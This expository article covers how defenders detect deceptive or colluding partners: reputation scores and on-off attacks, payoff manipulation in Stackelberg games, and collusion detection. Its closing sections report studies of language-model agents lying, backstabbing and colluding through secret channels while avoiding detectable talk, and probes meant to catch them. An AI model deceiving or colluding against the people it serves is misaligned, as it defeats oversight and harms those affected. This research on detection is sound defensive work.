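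A partner's cooperation can also depend on whether it knows when the relationship will end. According to *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma When the Number of Stages*, cooperation becomes possible in a finite game if the players' shared knowledge of its length is even slightly imperfect. The argument for defecting works backwards from a known last round, so uncertainty about that round undermines it. A defender may therefore keep a selfish partner cooperating for longer by not announcing when the partnership will end. This doesn't reveal whether the partner is honest, though, and a partner waiting for one valuable target may not care about the end date.

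Real people may not time their attacks as the theory predicts, either. When Ettinger and Jehiel ended the game immediately after the fifth message, the share of senders who told the truth four times and then lied fell from about 27 percent to 5 percent. In equilibrium, removing the later rounds should have made no difference. The researchers' model of coarse reasoning doesn't readily explain the drop, but they suggest that people may be less inclined to expect naive trust when the key round is also the last.

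### Reputation scores

Many defenders do not model the partner's plans at all, and rely on a score computed from its record. A common one is the beta score:

Score = (good acts + 1) ÷ (good acts + bad acts + 2)

A new partner starts with a score of 0.5. After 18 good acts, the score is 19/20, or 0.95. If the partner then attacks, the score falls to 19/21, or about 0.905, whether the defender loses one file or the whole company. Nineteen more good acts bring it back to 0.95.

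If each act has the same unknown probability of being good, and all values of that probability seem equally likely at first, the score is the best estimate of the probability that the next act will be good. These assumptions suit a machine that fails at random. But a thief's behaviour depends on what there is to gain, so a record of low-value transactions doesn't predict what the thief will do in a high-value one. The receivers who expected the same rate of lying in every round made a similar mistake.

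*Obtaining Reliable Feedback for Sanctioning Reputation Mechanisms* (2011) uses the term "signaling" for systems that help clients learn which providers are most capable of good service, and notes that these systems take too long to gather information to be practical in a large online market. Sanctioning systems instead aim to make bad behaviour unprofitable by penalizing it later. A beta score does this badly when one attack brings a large gain but lowers the score by less than 0.05.

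A partner that understands the formula can alternate between good and bad behaviour, which security researchers call an on-off attack. Suppose that the defender trusts anyone with a score of at least 0.9. The partner behaves well 17 times and attacks once, which leaves its score at 18/20, or exactly 0.9. If it then performs nine good acts before each new attack, its score never falls below 0.9 and it keeps the defender's trust.

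If each good act brings the defender 3 and each attack is a theft of 10, the defender still gains 17 in every cycle of nine good acts and one attack. If each attack takes 100 instead, the defender loses 73 per cycle, but the score is the same.

### Defences against on-off attacks

The obvious fix is to weight each act by its stakes. A good act worth 3 adds 3 to the good total, and a theft that causes a loss of 10 adds 10 to the bad total. Eighteen good acts give a score of 55/56, or 0.98, and a theft reduces it to 55/66, or 0.83. An attack that causes a loss of 100 would instead reduce it to 55/156, or 0.35.

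But this method still lets a partner build up credit by doing favours when it has no opportunity to steal. The defender can instead weight good acts by what the partner could have gained from behaving badly. In the access game, theft is impossible in the first two rounds, so good acts in those rounds get zero weight and the score stays at 0.5. This result matches the counterfactual score, but the method requires the same knowledge of the partner's options.

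Another defence is forgetting, in which the defender multiplies all past counts by some factor, say 0.9, before adding each new act. With that factor, even an endless record of good behaviour counts as only ten good acts, so past cooperation can't hide a new attack. After 200 good acts, one attack lowers the ordinary beta score from 0.995 to 0.990, while the score with forgetting drops from 0.92 to 0.83.

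The disadvantage is that the defender also forgets attacks. After 22 more rounds, an attack has only about a tenth of its original weight, so the rule benefits an attacker that strikes rarely. The defender can forget bad acts more slowly than good ones, though this also makes it harder for an honest partner to recover from an accident or a false report.

TrustGuard, which Srivatsa, Xiong and Liu presented in 2005, is a framework for peer-to-peer networks, in which computers deal directly with one another. It aims to counter partners that build up a reputation and then exploit it. Its trust value combines three quantities: current behaviour, average past behaviour, and the latest change in behaviour:

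Trust = α × current behaviour + β × past average + γ × change

The last term lowers trust immediately when behaviour suddenly deteriorates, even if the past average is excellent. Suppose the weights are α = 0.3, β = 0.5 and γ = 0.2, and a good act counts as 1 and an attack as 0. After 18 good acts, the trust value is 0.3 + 0.5 + 0 = 0.8. An attack changes current behaviour to 0, the average to 18/19 and the change to −1, so trust falls to 0.27.

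| Scoring rule | After 18 good acts | After a theft costing 10 | After an attack costing 100 instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta score | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Weighted by stakes | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| Forgetting, factor 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Current, past and change | 0.80 | 0.27 | 0.27 |

The rule with the change term reacts most sharply, but in this simple form it also doesn't account for the size of the damage. A defender could combine it with weighting by stakes. The defender would also have to decide how fast trust should return, since a partner that knows the rule can time its attacks accordingly.

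Better memory may not reduce the number of attacks. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) describes a sustainability game in which language-model agents can declare their intentions and then attack one another. The researchers classed a promise of peace followed by an attack as a "backstab". In runs where the agents had a memory of who had been truthful, more of the game's biosphere survived: 54 percent instead of 40 when the rules did not explicitly permit lying, and 61 instead of 46 when they did. But the number of attacks hardly changed. When lying was permitted, there were about 344 per run with or without the memory.

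All these rules respond to an attack only after it has happened, and each gives the thief and the honest partner the same score at the end of round 2. They can limit repeated theft when the defender survives the first loss and can refuse the next transaction. Against a partner that needs to attack only once, the defender has to limit what it exposes before the attack.

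## When the partner's payoffs are unknown or faked

To compute the self-interested stand-in, the defender has to know the partner's payoffs. Suppose that in the access game the defender believes the partner's payoff from stealing is 1, when it is really 6. A selfish agent has to give up 2 in the first two rounds to get access, so stealing for a payoff of 1 would leave it worse off. The stand-in therefore withholds throughout, and the baseline rises from −4 to 0. Every score drops by 4: the honest partner's from 13 to 9, the thief's from 0 to −4, the saboteur's from −10 to −14 and the withholder's from 4 to 0.

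The size of the error matters less than whether it crosses a threshold. The stand-in steals if the believed gain is more than 2, so a defender that puts the gain at 600 gets the same scores as one that knows the truth, while beliefs of 1.9 and 2.1 give different scores. The defender may also be unsure how much sharing each report lowers the partner's payoff. If it believes the loss is k per report, the stand-in steals when the believed gain is more than 2k.

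The defender can't reliably learn the partner's payoffs by asking, because the partner may have a reason to misreport them. A partner that wants a high score benefits from seeming strongly tempted to steal, because every score is 4 points higher when the defender thinks theft is worthwhile. One that wants access would rather seem not tempted at all. The defender may therefore prefer to infer the payoffs from what the partner does.

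### Learning payoffs from responses

Researchers have studied this inference mainly in Stackelberg security games. The defender has more targets than guards, so its plan gives each target i a coverage cᵢ, the probability that a guard is there. The attacker can learn these probabilities by watching, but not where the guards are on a particular day. Each side's expected payoff from an attack on target i is:

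cᵢ × (its payoff if the attack fails) + (1 − cᵢ) × (its payoff if the attack succeeds)

The usual solution is the strong Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the defender chooses its best plan given that the attacker will respond by choosing the target that is best for the attacker. If several targets are equally good for the attacker, it is assumed to pick the one the defender prefers. The defender can usually ensure this by guarding that target very slightly less.

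*Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with one guard and two targets, A and B. If an attack succeeds, the defender loses 1 and the attacker gains 3 from A or 1 from B. If it fails, both sides get 0. The defender does best to guard A three quarters of the time and B one quarter. The attacker then gains ¾ on average from attacking either target. It attacks A, and the defender loses ¼ on average.

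A defender that doesn't know the attacker's payoffs can try different plans and see where the attacks go. If it guards A with probability c and B the rest of the time, A is worth 3(1 − c) to the attacker and B is worth c. The attacker switches from A to B when c passes ¾, which reveals that it values A three times as much as B. The defender can locate the switching point to within a thousandth in ten trials by halving the range of possible values each time. It learns only the ratio, since an attacker with gains of 30 and 10 would switch at the same point. In the access game, the ratio would be enough, because the stand-in's choice depends only on how the gain from theft compares with the loss from sharing.

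But a partner's responses reflect all its motives, not just its material gains. An honest partner that cares about the defender responds as if sharing benefited it materially. If the defender gave the stand-in those inferred payoffs, the stand-in would share too, and the honest partner would score 0. The thief and the saboteur would also score 0, because each does what its inferred payoffs favor. The comparison is informative only if the defender can separate the partner's material payoffs from its other motives, which it can't do from the partner's choices alone.

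### Answering as another type would

The inference also assumes that the partner responds truthfully. *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (Gan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) drops this assumption. In its model, the defender knows the finite set of possible attacker types and their probabilities, but not which type it faces. The attacker can consistently behave as another type would, so that the defender learns the wrong type and chooses the wrong plan.

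In one example, a defender can patrol one of two conservation areas, and a poacher attacks one of them. The poacher is equally likely to be type A or type B, depending on how black-market prices affect its payoffs.

| Patrolled area | Attacked area | Defender | Poacher, type A | Poacher, type B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| 1 | 2 | −1 | ⅓ | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | −1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.99 | −1 | −1 |

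Against type A, the defender should patrol area 1 three quarters of the time. Type A then expects 0 from either area, and the defender gets 0.5 if type A attacks area 1. Against type B, the defender should split its time equally between the areas, which gives both sides 0. If both types responded truthfully, the defender would average 0.25.

Type A can do better by behaving like type B. The defender then divides its time equally, and type A attacks area 1 for an expected payoff of ½ × 3 − ½ × 1 = 1. The defender gets 0 whichever type it faces.

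Gan, Xu and colleagues respond with a policy, which fixes in advance the plan the defender will use for each type it seems to face. In this example, when the poacher behaves like type B, the defender still divides its time almost equally but patrols area 1 slightly more often. A real type B then prefers area 2, which lowers the defender's payoff against it from 0 to −0.005. A type A poacher posing as type B must also attack area 2, where its expected payoff is −⅓, so it does better to respond truthfully. The defender averages 0.2475, which is almost as much as with truthful poachers, compared with 0 from the best single plan for both types.

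There is always a policy that gives no type a reason to lie and does at least as well as the best single plan. But the paper proves that with many types, no fast algorithm for finding a policy can guarantee much more than the best possible payoff divided by the number of types, unless the computer science conjecture that P ≠ NP is false. The problem becomes tractable if the defender considers only policies that make truthfulness worthwhile and randomizes which response to induce.

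Such a policy can also earn the defender more. In an example with three equally likely types of poacher, one type values both areas equally. Without randomisation, at least one of the other two types can always profit by posing as it, and the defender's average payoff is at most ⅓. If the area that an apparent poacher of that type has to attack is chosen at random, neither of the other types gains by posing, and the defender's average payoff is ⅔.

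In simulations with random games, however, a defender that naively trusted a deceitful opponent usually did almost as well as if the opponent had been truthful. The loss grew with the number of possible types and was clearer when the types differed in how far their interests opposed the defender's. Gan, Xu and colleagues suggest that harmful and helpful lies may have cancelled each other out. Their example of a helpful lie is a prisoner's dilemma where one player commits first. The second player pretends to prefer mutual cooperation, the first commits to cooperating, and each loses 1 instead of 2.

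The lie helps because the liar has to keep cooperating to maintain it, and the model assumes that the liar does so. A selfish partner that must always act honestly is as useful as an honest one. The thief in the access game stops pretending in round 3, and the paper leaves that kind of switch to future work.

### Posing as a sworn enemy

In the two-target game, the attacker that values A at 3 can behave as if A were worth only 1. To do this, it switches targets when c passes ½, so the defender guards each target half the time. The attacker then attacks A. It expects 1.5 instead of 0.75, and the defender's loss doubles from ¼ to ½.

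The type the attacker imitates gains 1 wherever the defender loses 1, which makes the game zero-sum. Gan, Guo and colleagues prove that in every game of the kind they study, one of the attacker's best lies leads the defender to its maximin plan, the plan that limits its loss against the most harmful attack. If this plan leaves no target completely safe or completely open, all the attacker's best lies lead to it, and one of them is to pose as a type whose payoffs are the exact opposite of the defender's. The defender could have worked out its maximin plan without observing the attacker, so it has learned nothing useful from observing.

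The defender can make this lie unprofitable with a small change. Suppose it guards A 50 percent of the time and B 49 percent whenever the attacker appears to value them equally. An attacker who really did value them equally would choose B, so the impostor must also choose B to keep up the lie. Its expected payoff is then 0.51, less than the 0.75 it would get by being truthful.

To compare policies, the researchers shift all payoffs so that none is negative, then divide the defender's payoff by what it would have received from a truthful attacker of the same type. A policy's efficiency is the lowest of these ratios over all types. When the list of types is finite, a fast algorithm can find the most efficient policy because security games have more structure than the general games in the other paper. For unknown types, the researchers propose a rule of thumb. The defender picks at random among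 the targets that are equally good for the type the attacker appears to be, favouring those that are better for the defender, and induces the attacker to choose the selected target.

In random games, ignoring manipulation made very little difference. But when the possible types always included one whose interests were exactly opposed to the defender's, the best policy did much better than the naive one that ignored manipulation, and sometimes came close to the payoff the defender would get if the partner were truthful. This case matters most in security, where a partner can easily pass for an enemy.

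### More freedom to lie, and some limits

*Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (Birmpas, Gan and colleagues, 2020) removes the restriction to a fixed list of types and lets the follower (the second mover in a Stackelberg game) distort its payoffs in any way. It shows that the follower can compute its best fake payoffs efficiently in any finite game.

In one of their games, which works like haggling, the leader either demands or concedes, and the follower accepts or walks away. If the follower accepts, a demand gives the leader 1 and the follower 0, and a concession does the reverse. Walking away gives the leader 0 and the follower, say, 0.1. The leader should demand 90 percent of the time, which gives it 0.9 and leaves the follower with 0.1, just enough for it to accept. If the follower acts as if walking away were worth 1, the leader has to concede every time, and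 the follower gets 1.

A follower that fakes its responses cannot push the leader below its maximin payoff, because the leader can always secure that payoff by ignoring what it has learned. In the haggling game, the leader's maximin payoff is 0, so the follower takes everything by lying.

Defenders can also try to learn from noisy data. Shi, Procaccia and colleagues (2019), in *Learning and Planning in the Feature Deception Problem*, consider an attacker that chooses among computers according to visible features such as the operating system and open ports. The more a computer's features appeal to it, the more likely it is to attack that computer. The defender can learn the weight of each of m features by observing enough attacks on m different arrangements. It can tolerate some fake attacks, provided that their share is no more than:

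ερ ÷ (4αm)

Here, ε sets the accuracy, ρ is the lowest probability with which the attacker chooses any target, and α depends on the arrangements. With five features, ε = 0.1, ρ = 0.05 and α = 1, the result tolerates one contaminated attack in 4,000, and the learned scores may still be off by 30 percent. It doesn't protect the defender against an attacker that imitates another type, because that attacker fakes all its responses.

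*Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Games With Unknown Follower's Types* (2026) presents a method for a leader that meets a new follower each round. Earlier methods required the leader to know the payoffs of every possible follower type. This one requires neither those payoffs nor the probabilities of the types, and still brings the leader's average loss per round towards zero. However, each follower must respond according to its true type.

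How much a lying follower can distort depends on how much lying it can afford, according to Güçlü, Bose and Başar (2026), in *Learning under Bounded Manipulation for Quadratic Incentive Design*. Their leader sets incentives in each of T rounds and estimates the follower's type from noisy observations of its actions. The follower can depart from its best immediate response to shift the estimate, which lowers its own payoff in that round. A budget C limits the total of these departures, each of them squared. Compared with knowing the type from the start, the leader's total loss under the best learning rule grows in proportion to:

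max{log T, min{C, T}}

Over 10,000 rounds, a budget of 50 adds a loss on the order of 50, or about 0.005 per round. If the budget grows in proportion to the number of rounds, the loss per round never disappears. The proof relies on the fact that if the leader can tell two similar types apart accurately, one of them has an incentive to pose as the other. Güçlü and colleagues also found a case where some manipulation reduced the leader's loss because it offset a bias in the leader's learning rule.

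Some defenders hedge against a wrong model of the attacker instead of trying to learn the right one. In Rahman, Sayed and colleagues' *Beyond Best Response* (2026), it is the defender that deceives, by placing decoys in a computer network. The attacker makes mistakes, following a rule known as quantal response:

Probability of attacking target j ∝ exp(λ × expected payoff from j)

At λ = 0 the attacker chooses at random, and as λ grows its choices approach a perfect best response. The defender chooses its decoys with these mistakes in mind. The standard solution instead assumes that an indifferent attacker will favour the defender, which matters in networks with several identical servers. In one game with 16 machines, the defender's predicted payoff under the standard solution was −76.92, but its payoff against an attacker that made mistakes was about −77.4.

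The quantal plan did better than the standard one in all 144 combinations of assumed and true λ across four games. But the gains in that 16-machine game were only 0.03 to 0.49, on a loss of about 77. Rahman and colleagues also report gains of 46 to 175 percent in separate tests with rescaled payoffs. Their plan did slightly worse against attackers that nearly always made the best choice.

The same rule can make the change in the access game's baseline less abrupt. Suppose the stand-in chooses only between withholding throughout and sharing twice to steal, with λ = 1. If the defender believes theft is worth 1, the stand-in steals with probability 0.27 and the honest partner scores 10.1. The score rises to 11.9 if the defender believes theft is worth 3, and to 12.9 if it believes 6. A small error in this belief near the threshold then changes the score only a little, but the defender also has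 to choose λ without knowing its correct value.

### Assuming the worst

A defender can avoid being fooled by preparing for the most harmful partner possible instead of trying to infer the partner's payoffs. No imitation can then make it change its plan. In the two-target game, it guards each target half the time and loses ½. If it tries to learn the attacker's payoffs instead, it loses ½ to an attacker that lies and ¼ to a truthful one that prefers target A. Gan, Guo and colleagues note a less drastic option of preparing for any payoffs within known limits. This is also immune to manipulation, but the plan is weaker than one based on accurate information.

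*Exploiting an Adversary's Intentions in Graphical Coordination Games* (Collins and Brown, 2020) examines when such caution has a large downside. In its game, agents in a network each choose one of two conventions, x or y, and benefit from matching their neighbours. Matching on x yields a payoff higher by α, and choosing y reduces an agent's payoff by a small amount p. An adversary attaches k impostors that always choose y, which may lead real agents to choose y too. A connected group with m links and n agents switches to y once at least mα + np impostors target it.

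The operator has to lay out the network without knowing the adversary's aim. A malicious adversary wants to minimise everyone's total payoff, while an "advertiser" just wants as many agents as possible to choose y. In one of the paper's examples, the best layout depends on the number of impostors as follows:

| Impostors | Best layout against a malicious adversary | Best layout against an advertiser |
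|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 117 | One long chain | One long chain |
| 117 to 182 | Separate pairs | One dense cluster, the rest isolated |
| 183 or more | Separate pairs | Separate pairs |

When the adversary is weak, an operator that prepares for malice loses little, and the relative loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√m or faster as the network's total number of links, m, grows. In the middle range, it loses a lot. The dense cluster leaves many agents isolated, and converting each one takes only a single impostor. An advertiser, which cares only about the number of converts, uses its impostors on these agents and does little damage, whereas a malicious adversary would ignore them and attack the cluster. The operator's best possible total is therefore higher against an advertiser than against a malicious adversary, by roughly k(2α − p)/3 or more, and an operator that assumes malice gives up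 this advantage.

These exact ranges are specific to an example with three possible layouts, but the reason for them applies more generally. Information about motives is useful only if it would change what the defender does. In the access game, the defender should refuse access to both the thief and the saboteur, so it gains nothing by working out which one it faces. The difference would matter if the defender could use either backups or encryption but not both, since backups help against destruction and encryption helps against theft.

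Assuming the worst about a partner leads to strict precautions when the defender chooses a plan, but the defender should not set the baseline that way, because it makes the score very lenient. If the baseline were the most harmful policy, it would be the saboteur's −14. The honest partner would then score 23, the withholder 14 and the saboteur 0, while the thief would score 10 for stealing when it could have destroyed everything.

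### Reporting a range

The defender can compute the scores for every set of partner payoffs it considers plausible, instead of relying on one estimate. In the access game, these sets reduce to a few cases because the score depends only on what the stand-in does.

| What the defender believes about the partner's payoffs | Stand-in's plan | Honest partner | Thief | Saboteur | Withholder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
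| Sharing pays, and nothing pays more | Share throughout | 0 | −13 | −23 | −9 |
| Sharing costs 1, and no attack pays more than 2 | Withhold | 9 | −4 | −14 | 0 |
| Theft pays more than 2 and more than destruction | Share twice, steal | 13 | 0 | −10 | 4 |
| Destruction pays more than 2 and more than theft | Share twice, destroy | 23 | 10 | 0 | 14 |

The honest partner can't score below zero and the saboteur can't score above it, because no partner could treat the defender better than the honest partner does or worse than the saboteur does. The thief's and the withholder's scores change sign depending on what the defender assumes, so a single score for either would reflect those assumptions more than the partner.

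A defender can often rule out some of the rows. It can drop the first if the partner earns nothing by sharing, but it must keep the last if a rival firm would pay the partner to destroy the defender's servers. If the defender is sure that the partner would gain between 3 and 10 from theft and nothing from destruction, only the third row remains, and the defender doesn't need a more precise estimate. But if it thinks the gain from theft is between 1 and 10, it should report that the thief scores either −4 or 0 and the withholder either 0 or 4, depending on whether the gain exceeds 2.

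To settle that question, the defender needs evidence that the partner can't easily fake. In the poaching example, a defender can get such evidence by surveying past black-market prices, without observing the poacher. The price of stolen data would similarly help show whether a theft was worth two rounds of sharing, whatever type the partner was pretending to be.

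## Detecting agents that cooperate with each other against the rest

Suppose the thief in the access game has an accomplice and hands over half of the 6 it gains. The self-interested stand-in would have committed the same theft and kept everything. If only the defender's payoff counts as welfare, this thief scores 0, like any other thief. It also scores 0 if the analyst adds up everyone's payoffs, because the gift only moves 3 from the thief to the accomplice. If only the accomplice's payoff counts, the thief scores 3 and appears cooperative.

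Cooperation between some agents can harm others, so anyone scoring cooperativeness has to specify whose welfare counts. A defender with several partners also needs to know what they do for each other. In *Automating Collusion Detection in Sequential Games*, Mazrooei, Archibald and Bowling (2013) define collusion as deliberate cooperation between two or more parties to the detriment of the others. According to *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (2026), the usual definition also requires the colluders to depart from prescribed rules or norms.

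Agents can collude without making an illegal move. In poker, one player can re-raise whenever a partner raises, regardless of its own cards. This drives other players out of the hand, so the pair wins the pot more often. Detection systems have typically compared behaviour with patterns from past cases, so they can miss new methods of collusion.

### Recording who helped whom

Mazrooei and colleagues look for the effects of collusion instead of its methods. Their collusion table records how much each player's actions changed every player's prospects. It relies on a value function, V, which estimates what a player can expect to win by the end of the hand, given everything that has happened so far. The effect of player k on player j is:

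C(j, k) = Σ (Vⱼ after k's action − Vⱼ before it)

The sum includes all of k's actions in the hand. The round scores against the self-interested stand-in used the same kind of before-and-after difference, but the table has a separate entry for each player affected. The Shapley value divides a joint result among the players but doesn't show who helped whom.

In an invented example, Ann, Ben and Cal play one hand, in which Ann raises twice. Her first raise increases Ben's expected winnings from 1 to 4, and her second increases them from 2 to 4, so her effect on Ben is 3 + 2 = 5.

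| Effect on | Ann's actions | Ben's actions | Cal's actions | Luck of the cards | Winnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | −2 | 6 | −1 | −4 | −1 |
| Ben | 5 | −1 | −1 | −6 | −3 |
| Cal | −3 | −5 | 2 | 10 | 4 |

Each column adds up to zero because poker only moves money between players. Each row adds up to the player's winnings, assuming everybody's expected winnings started at zero. Cal won the hand because the cards favoured him by 10, so the winnings alone would not show what the other two did to him.

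Mazrooei and colleagues derive two scores from the table. The total impact score adds the four effects that a pair's members had on themselves and each other. For Ann and Ben, this is −2 + 5 + 6 − 1 = 8, compared with −4 for Ann and Cal and −5 for Ben and Cal. With three players, a pair's total impact equals the amount the third player lost through the pair's actions, which for Ann and Ben is 3 + 5 = 8.

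The marginal impact score adds up how much better each member of a pair treats its partner than it treats the others on average. Ann's effect on Ben was 8 higher than her effect on Cal, and Ben's effect on Ann was 11 higher than his effect on Cal, so the pair scores 19. The other two pairs score −8 and −11. A single hand is weak evidence, so the researchers average the scores over many hands.

The method assumes only that colluders gain together at the expense of others, which is part of the definition of collusion. Neither formula includes specific moves such as raising or folding, so nobody has to guess the colluders' tactics. Some attackers don't gain, however. If two saboteurs each gave up 2 to damage the defender, their total impact score would be negative, because it counts only what a pair does for itself. The marginal score would still flag them, since they hurt the defender more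 than they hurt each other.

### The poker experiments

Mazrooei and colleagues knew of no suitable records of human games in which the colluders had been identified, so they built a population of poker programs. The programs played a shortened three-player version of Texas Hold'em with two rounds of betting, and learned by playing against themselves. The researchers created colluders by having each one maximise its own winnings plus 0.9 times its partner's. Mazrooei (2012), in *Collusion Detection in Sequential Games*, explains that with a weight very close to 1, colluders act almost at random once everyone else has folded, because each scores almost the same whichever of them wins.

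There were seven types of agent, each in a strong and a weak version:

- Colluder A and Colluder B helped each other when they met and otherwise played normally.
- The non-colluder always played normally.
- The defender played normally except against a colluding pair, when it switched to a strategy designed for that situation.
- The paranoid agent always used that defensive strategy.
- Two "accidental colluders" always played to help the neighbour on their right or left, whoever it was.

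Each of the 364 possible trios played a million hands, and the researchers ranked all 91 pairs. The scores below are in thousandths of a big blind (a standard compulsory bet) per hand, with a margin of error of about 15. Both value functions assumed that everyone would play the rest of the hand honestly, but they assumed different levels of skill.

| Pair | Total impact, strong value function | Marginal impact, strong | Total impact, medium value function | Marginal impact, medium |
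|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong colluders | 100.6 | 109.2 | 89.0 | 110.7 |
| Weak colluders | 38.6 | 45.4 | 30.6 | 41.7 |
| Accidental: strong right and weak right | 37.5 | 119.6 | 34.8 | 123.8 |
| Accidental: strong left and strong right | 34.9 | 22.0 | 36.6 | 35.3 |
| Highest of all other pairs | 9.2 | 5.4 | 13.3 | 14.0 |

The same four pairs ranked highest in every column. Detecting the weak colluders is more impressive because each lost money over the whole experiment. When Mazrooei ranked pairs by combined winnings, the weak colluders came only eleventh. The same four pairs also ranked highest in a smaller test with 100,000 hands per trio and the medium value function. That is a realistic amount of data for poker, where professionals often play more than 400,000 hands a year online, but few defenders interact with a partner that many times.

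The scores did not separate deliberate from accidental colluders, and one accidental pair had the highest marginal impact. Flagging an accidental pair is a false alarm if the rules forbid only deliberate cooperation, but it is correct if the defender wants to know whose play benefits whom at the defender's expense. Mazrooei and colleagues present the ranking as a way to decide which pairs human investigators should examine first.

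The strong value function also had an advantage that a real investigator would lack, because it came from the strong non-colluder, a member of the population. The medium value function came from a strategy that no agent used, and it worked nearly as well.

A much cruder value function, which assumed that every player would call (match the current bet) for the rest of the hand, failed when Mazrooei tried it on two matches of a million hands each. Both matches had two strong colluders and one honest opponent. The colluders ranked first on only one of the five scores in her thesis, by 199.8 to 175.3 in one match and 184.9 to 183.2 in the other.

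A match between three honest players with the same strategy shows why. With the crude value function, their measured effects on their own winnings ranged from 332 to 572, though they were doing nothing unusual. With the better one, no entry in the table was larger than 2. The crude table mostly measured how real players, who fold and raise, differ from an imaginary player who only calls. Any comparison policy that is unlike the way real players play can cause the same problem.

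In another experiment, all five scores failed to detect a pair of weak colluding agents, even with a good value function. These agents could only distinguish good cards from bad ones, and their collusion brought no profit. A defender might still want to know about such a pair, since incompetent colluders can improve.

### Looking at moves or friendships instead

Bonjour, Aggarwal and Bhargava (2022), in *Information theoretic approach to detect collusion in multi-agent games*, look for a statistical connection between players' actions. They use mutual information, which measures how much knowing one player's action X tells you about another's action Y:

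I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) × log₂ [p(x, y) ÷ (p(x) × p(y))]

Here p(x, y) is the probability that the two actions occur together, and p(x) and p(y) are their separate probabilities. Suppose two players of rock-paper-scissors each choose every move a third of the time. The mutual information is 0 if they choose independently and log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, if they always make the same move. Bonjour and colleagues report that the method detects varying levels of collusion in repeated rock-paper-scissors and also works in poker.

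This approach works without a value function, but only if the agents' behaviour varies. If a guard always leaves the side door unlocked and an accomplice always enters through it, knowing one action doesn't help predict the other, so the mutual information is 0. A collusion table would detect this pair if its value function assumed that guards normally lock doors.

The actions of honest agents can also share mutual information. Two firms that update their servers whenever the same public warning appears will act alike without any agreement. An analyst who knows about the warning can control for it by comparing the firms only on days with a warning, or only on days without one. Even without this correction, a collusion table should not show the firms as colluding, as long as their updates don't harm anyone else.

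Suspects are hard to find among the many thousands of players in a large online game. Greige, De Mesentier Silva and colleagues (2022), in *Collusion Detection in Team-Based Multiplayer Games*, studied a game in which 20 teams fight until one is left. Some opposing teams secretly agree to spare each other and attack the rest. One of the study's two datasets covers 113,060 matches and 173,603 players over three days.

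The game's designers had confirmed fewer than 100 colluders, too few to train a detector on labelled examples. The researchers therefore used Isolation Forest, an algorithm that picks out unusual cases. For each pair of opponents, they considered how close together the two players started, how close their final ranks were, how many matches they shared, how many of those were consecutive, and whether they had also played as teammates.

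If results were random, two given teams would finish in the top ten and one rank apart in about 4.7 percent of matches. The chance of this happening in exactly three of five matches would be 0.00094. But good teams often finish near the top, so two honest teams of experts could look suspicious, especially if their members were friends who played at the same hours and liked the same starting area. Colluders could avoid attention by starting far apart, meeting in few matches and never playing on the same team.

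### How often an accusation is right

Even an accurate test produces mostly false accusations when collusion is rare. Suppose 1 pair in 1,000 colludes, and a test catches 95 percent of colluding pairs but also flags 1 percent of honest ones. Among 100,000 pairs, 100 collude and the test flags 95 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 honest pairs. The probability that a flagged pair is colluding is therefore:

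95 ÷ (95 + 999) ≈ 0.087, or about 9 percent

In the poker experiment, 2 of the 91 pairs were deliberate colluders. At that rate, about 68 percent of the pairs flagged by the same test would actually be colluders, so a detector that does well in a small experiment can do badly in a large population.

Reducing false alarms to 0.1 percent would raise the figure from 9 to 49 percent. Adding a second test with the original error rates would instead raise it to 90 percent, but only if the two tests made independent mistakes. Two tests that both react to friends playing together would often flag the same innocent pairs. Greige and colleagues consider banning an innocent player worse than missing a cheater, so their system only refers suspects to the game's designers for review.

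### Collusion among AI agents

Researchers have begun to run similar tests on teams of language models. In *Colosseum* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), agents share a task such as scheduling meetings or transferring hospital patients. The researchers calculate each agent's regret, which is how much more reward it could have earned by changing its own action while the others kept theirs. Their "coalition advantage" is then:

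Average regret of the other agents − average regret of the suspected coalition

For each of 19 models, the researchers gave two agents a secret channel and compared the results with those of a team that had only a public channel. They told the pair to maximise its joint reward in one condition but not in the other. Another language model read the conversations and rated the evidence of collusion from 0 to 5.

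| Change after adding a secret channel | Pair told to favour itself | Pair given no such instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Coalition advantage rose | 15 of 19 models | 11 of 19 models |
| Conversation rating rose by at least 1 | 15 of 19 models | 2 of 19 models |

The 11 models in the last column are weak evidence of spontaneous collusion. Any increase counted, however small, so about half the models could have shown one by chance. The channel also let the pair communicate more, which might help them even if the channel weren't secret.

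The two measures hardly agreed about which models colluded most. Some agents planned collusion in their messages but often chose harmless actions, while others gained an advantage without saying anything suspicious.

In the hospital task, the researchers told some coalitions to help themselves without reducing the team's total reward. Coalitions that included the agent in charge of shared resources usually gained an advantage while the team's total stayed near its normal level. A defender who looked only at total welfare would have missed this. Measuring coalition advantage can reveal such a pair if the analyst already knows which agents to suspect, whereas a collusion table can rank every pair.

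Other detectors examine the agents' internal activity. In *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, Mohsin and Rahman (2026) tested probes, small classifiers trained on the numbers a model computes while it writes. In their main task, a committee of three to eight agents discusses a case and votes, while hidden colluders try to push through the worse option. Reading the discussion has limited use for detecting them, because in 57 percent of attempts no colluder argued publicly for that option before the vote.

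In tests of two earlier detectors, all the colluders and none of the honest agents had received instructions to collude, so a detector could do well just by recognising the instructions. Mohsin and Rahman added agents that received the same instructions and refused them. Their reconstruction of one published detector flagged the refusers almost as often as the colluders (85 and 88 percent), but flagged only 19 percent of the agents that had received no special instructions.

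Their own best probe caught 86 percent of attempts before the vote with 1 percent false alarms, and it distinguished colluders from refusers almost perfectly. But it relied mostly on the prompt, which for refusers included a note that they had declined. When the researchers removed the instruction and the private messages, the probability that the probe scored a random colluder above a random refuser fell from 1.00 to 0.61, where 0.5 is chance.

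The researchers then gave agents identical prompts, let them choose whether to collude, and trained a probe on those choices. With the instruction removed, the probe ranked colluders above refusers 73 percent of the time. At a false alarm rate of 1 percent, it caught 45 percent of attempts. If 1 committee in 1,000 contained colluders, only about 4 percent of its alarms would be correct.

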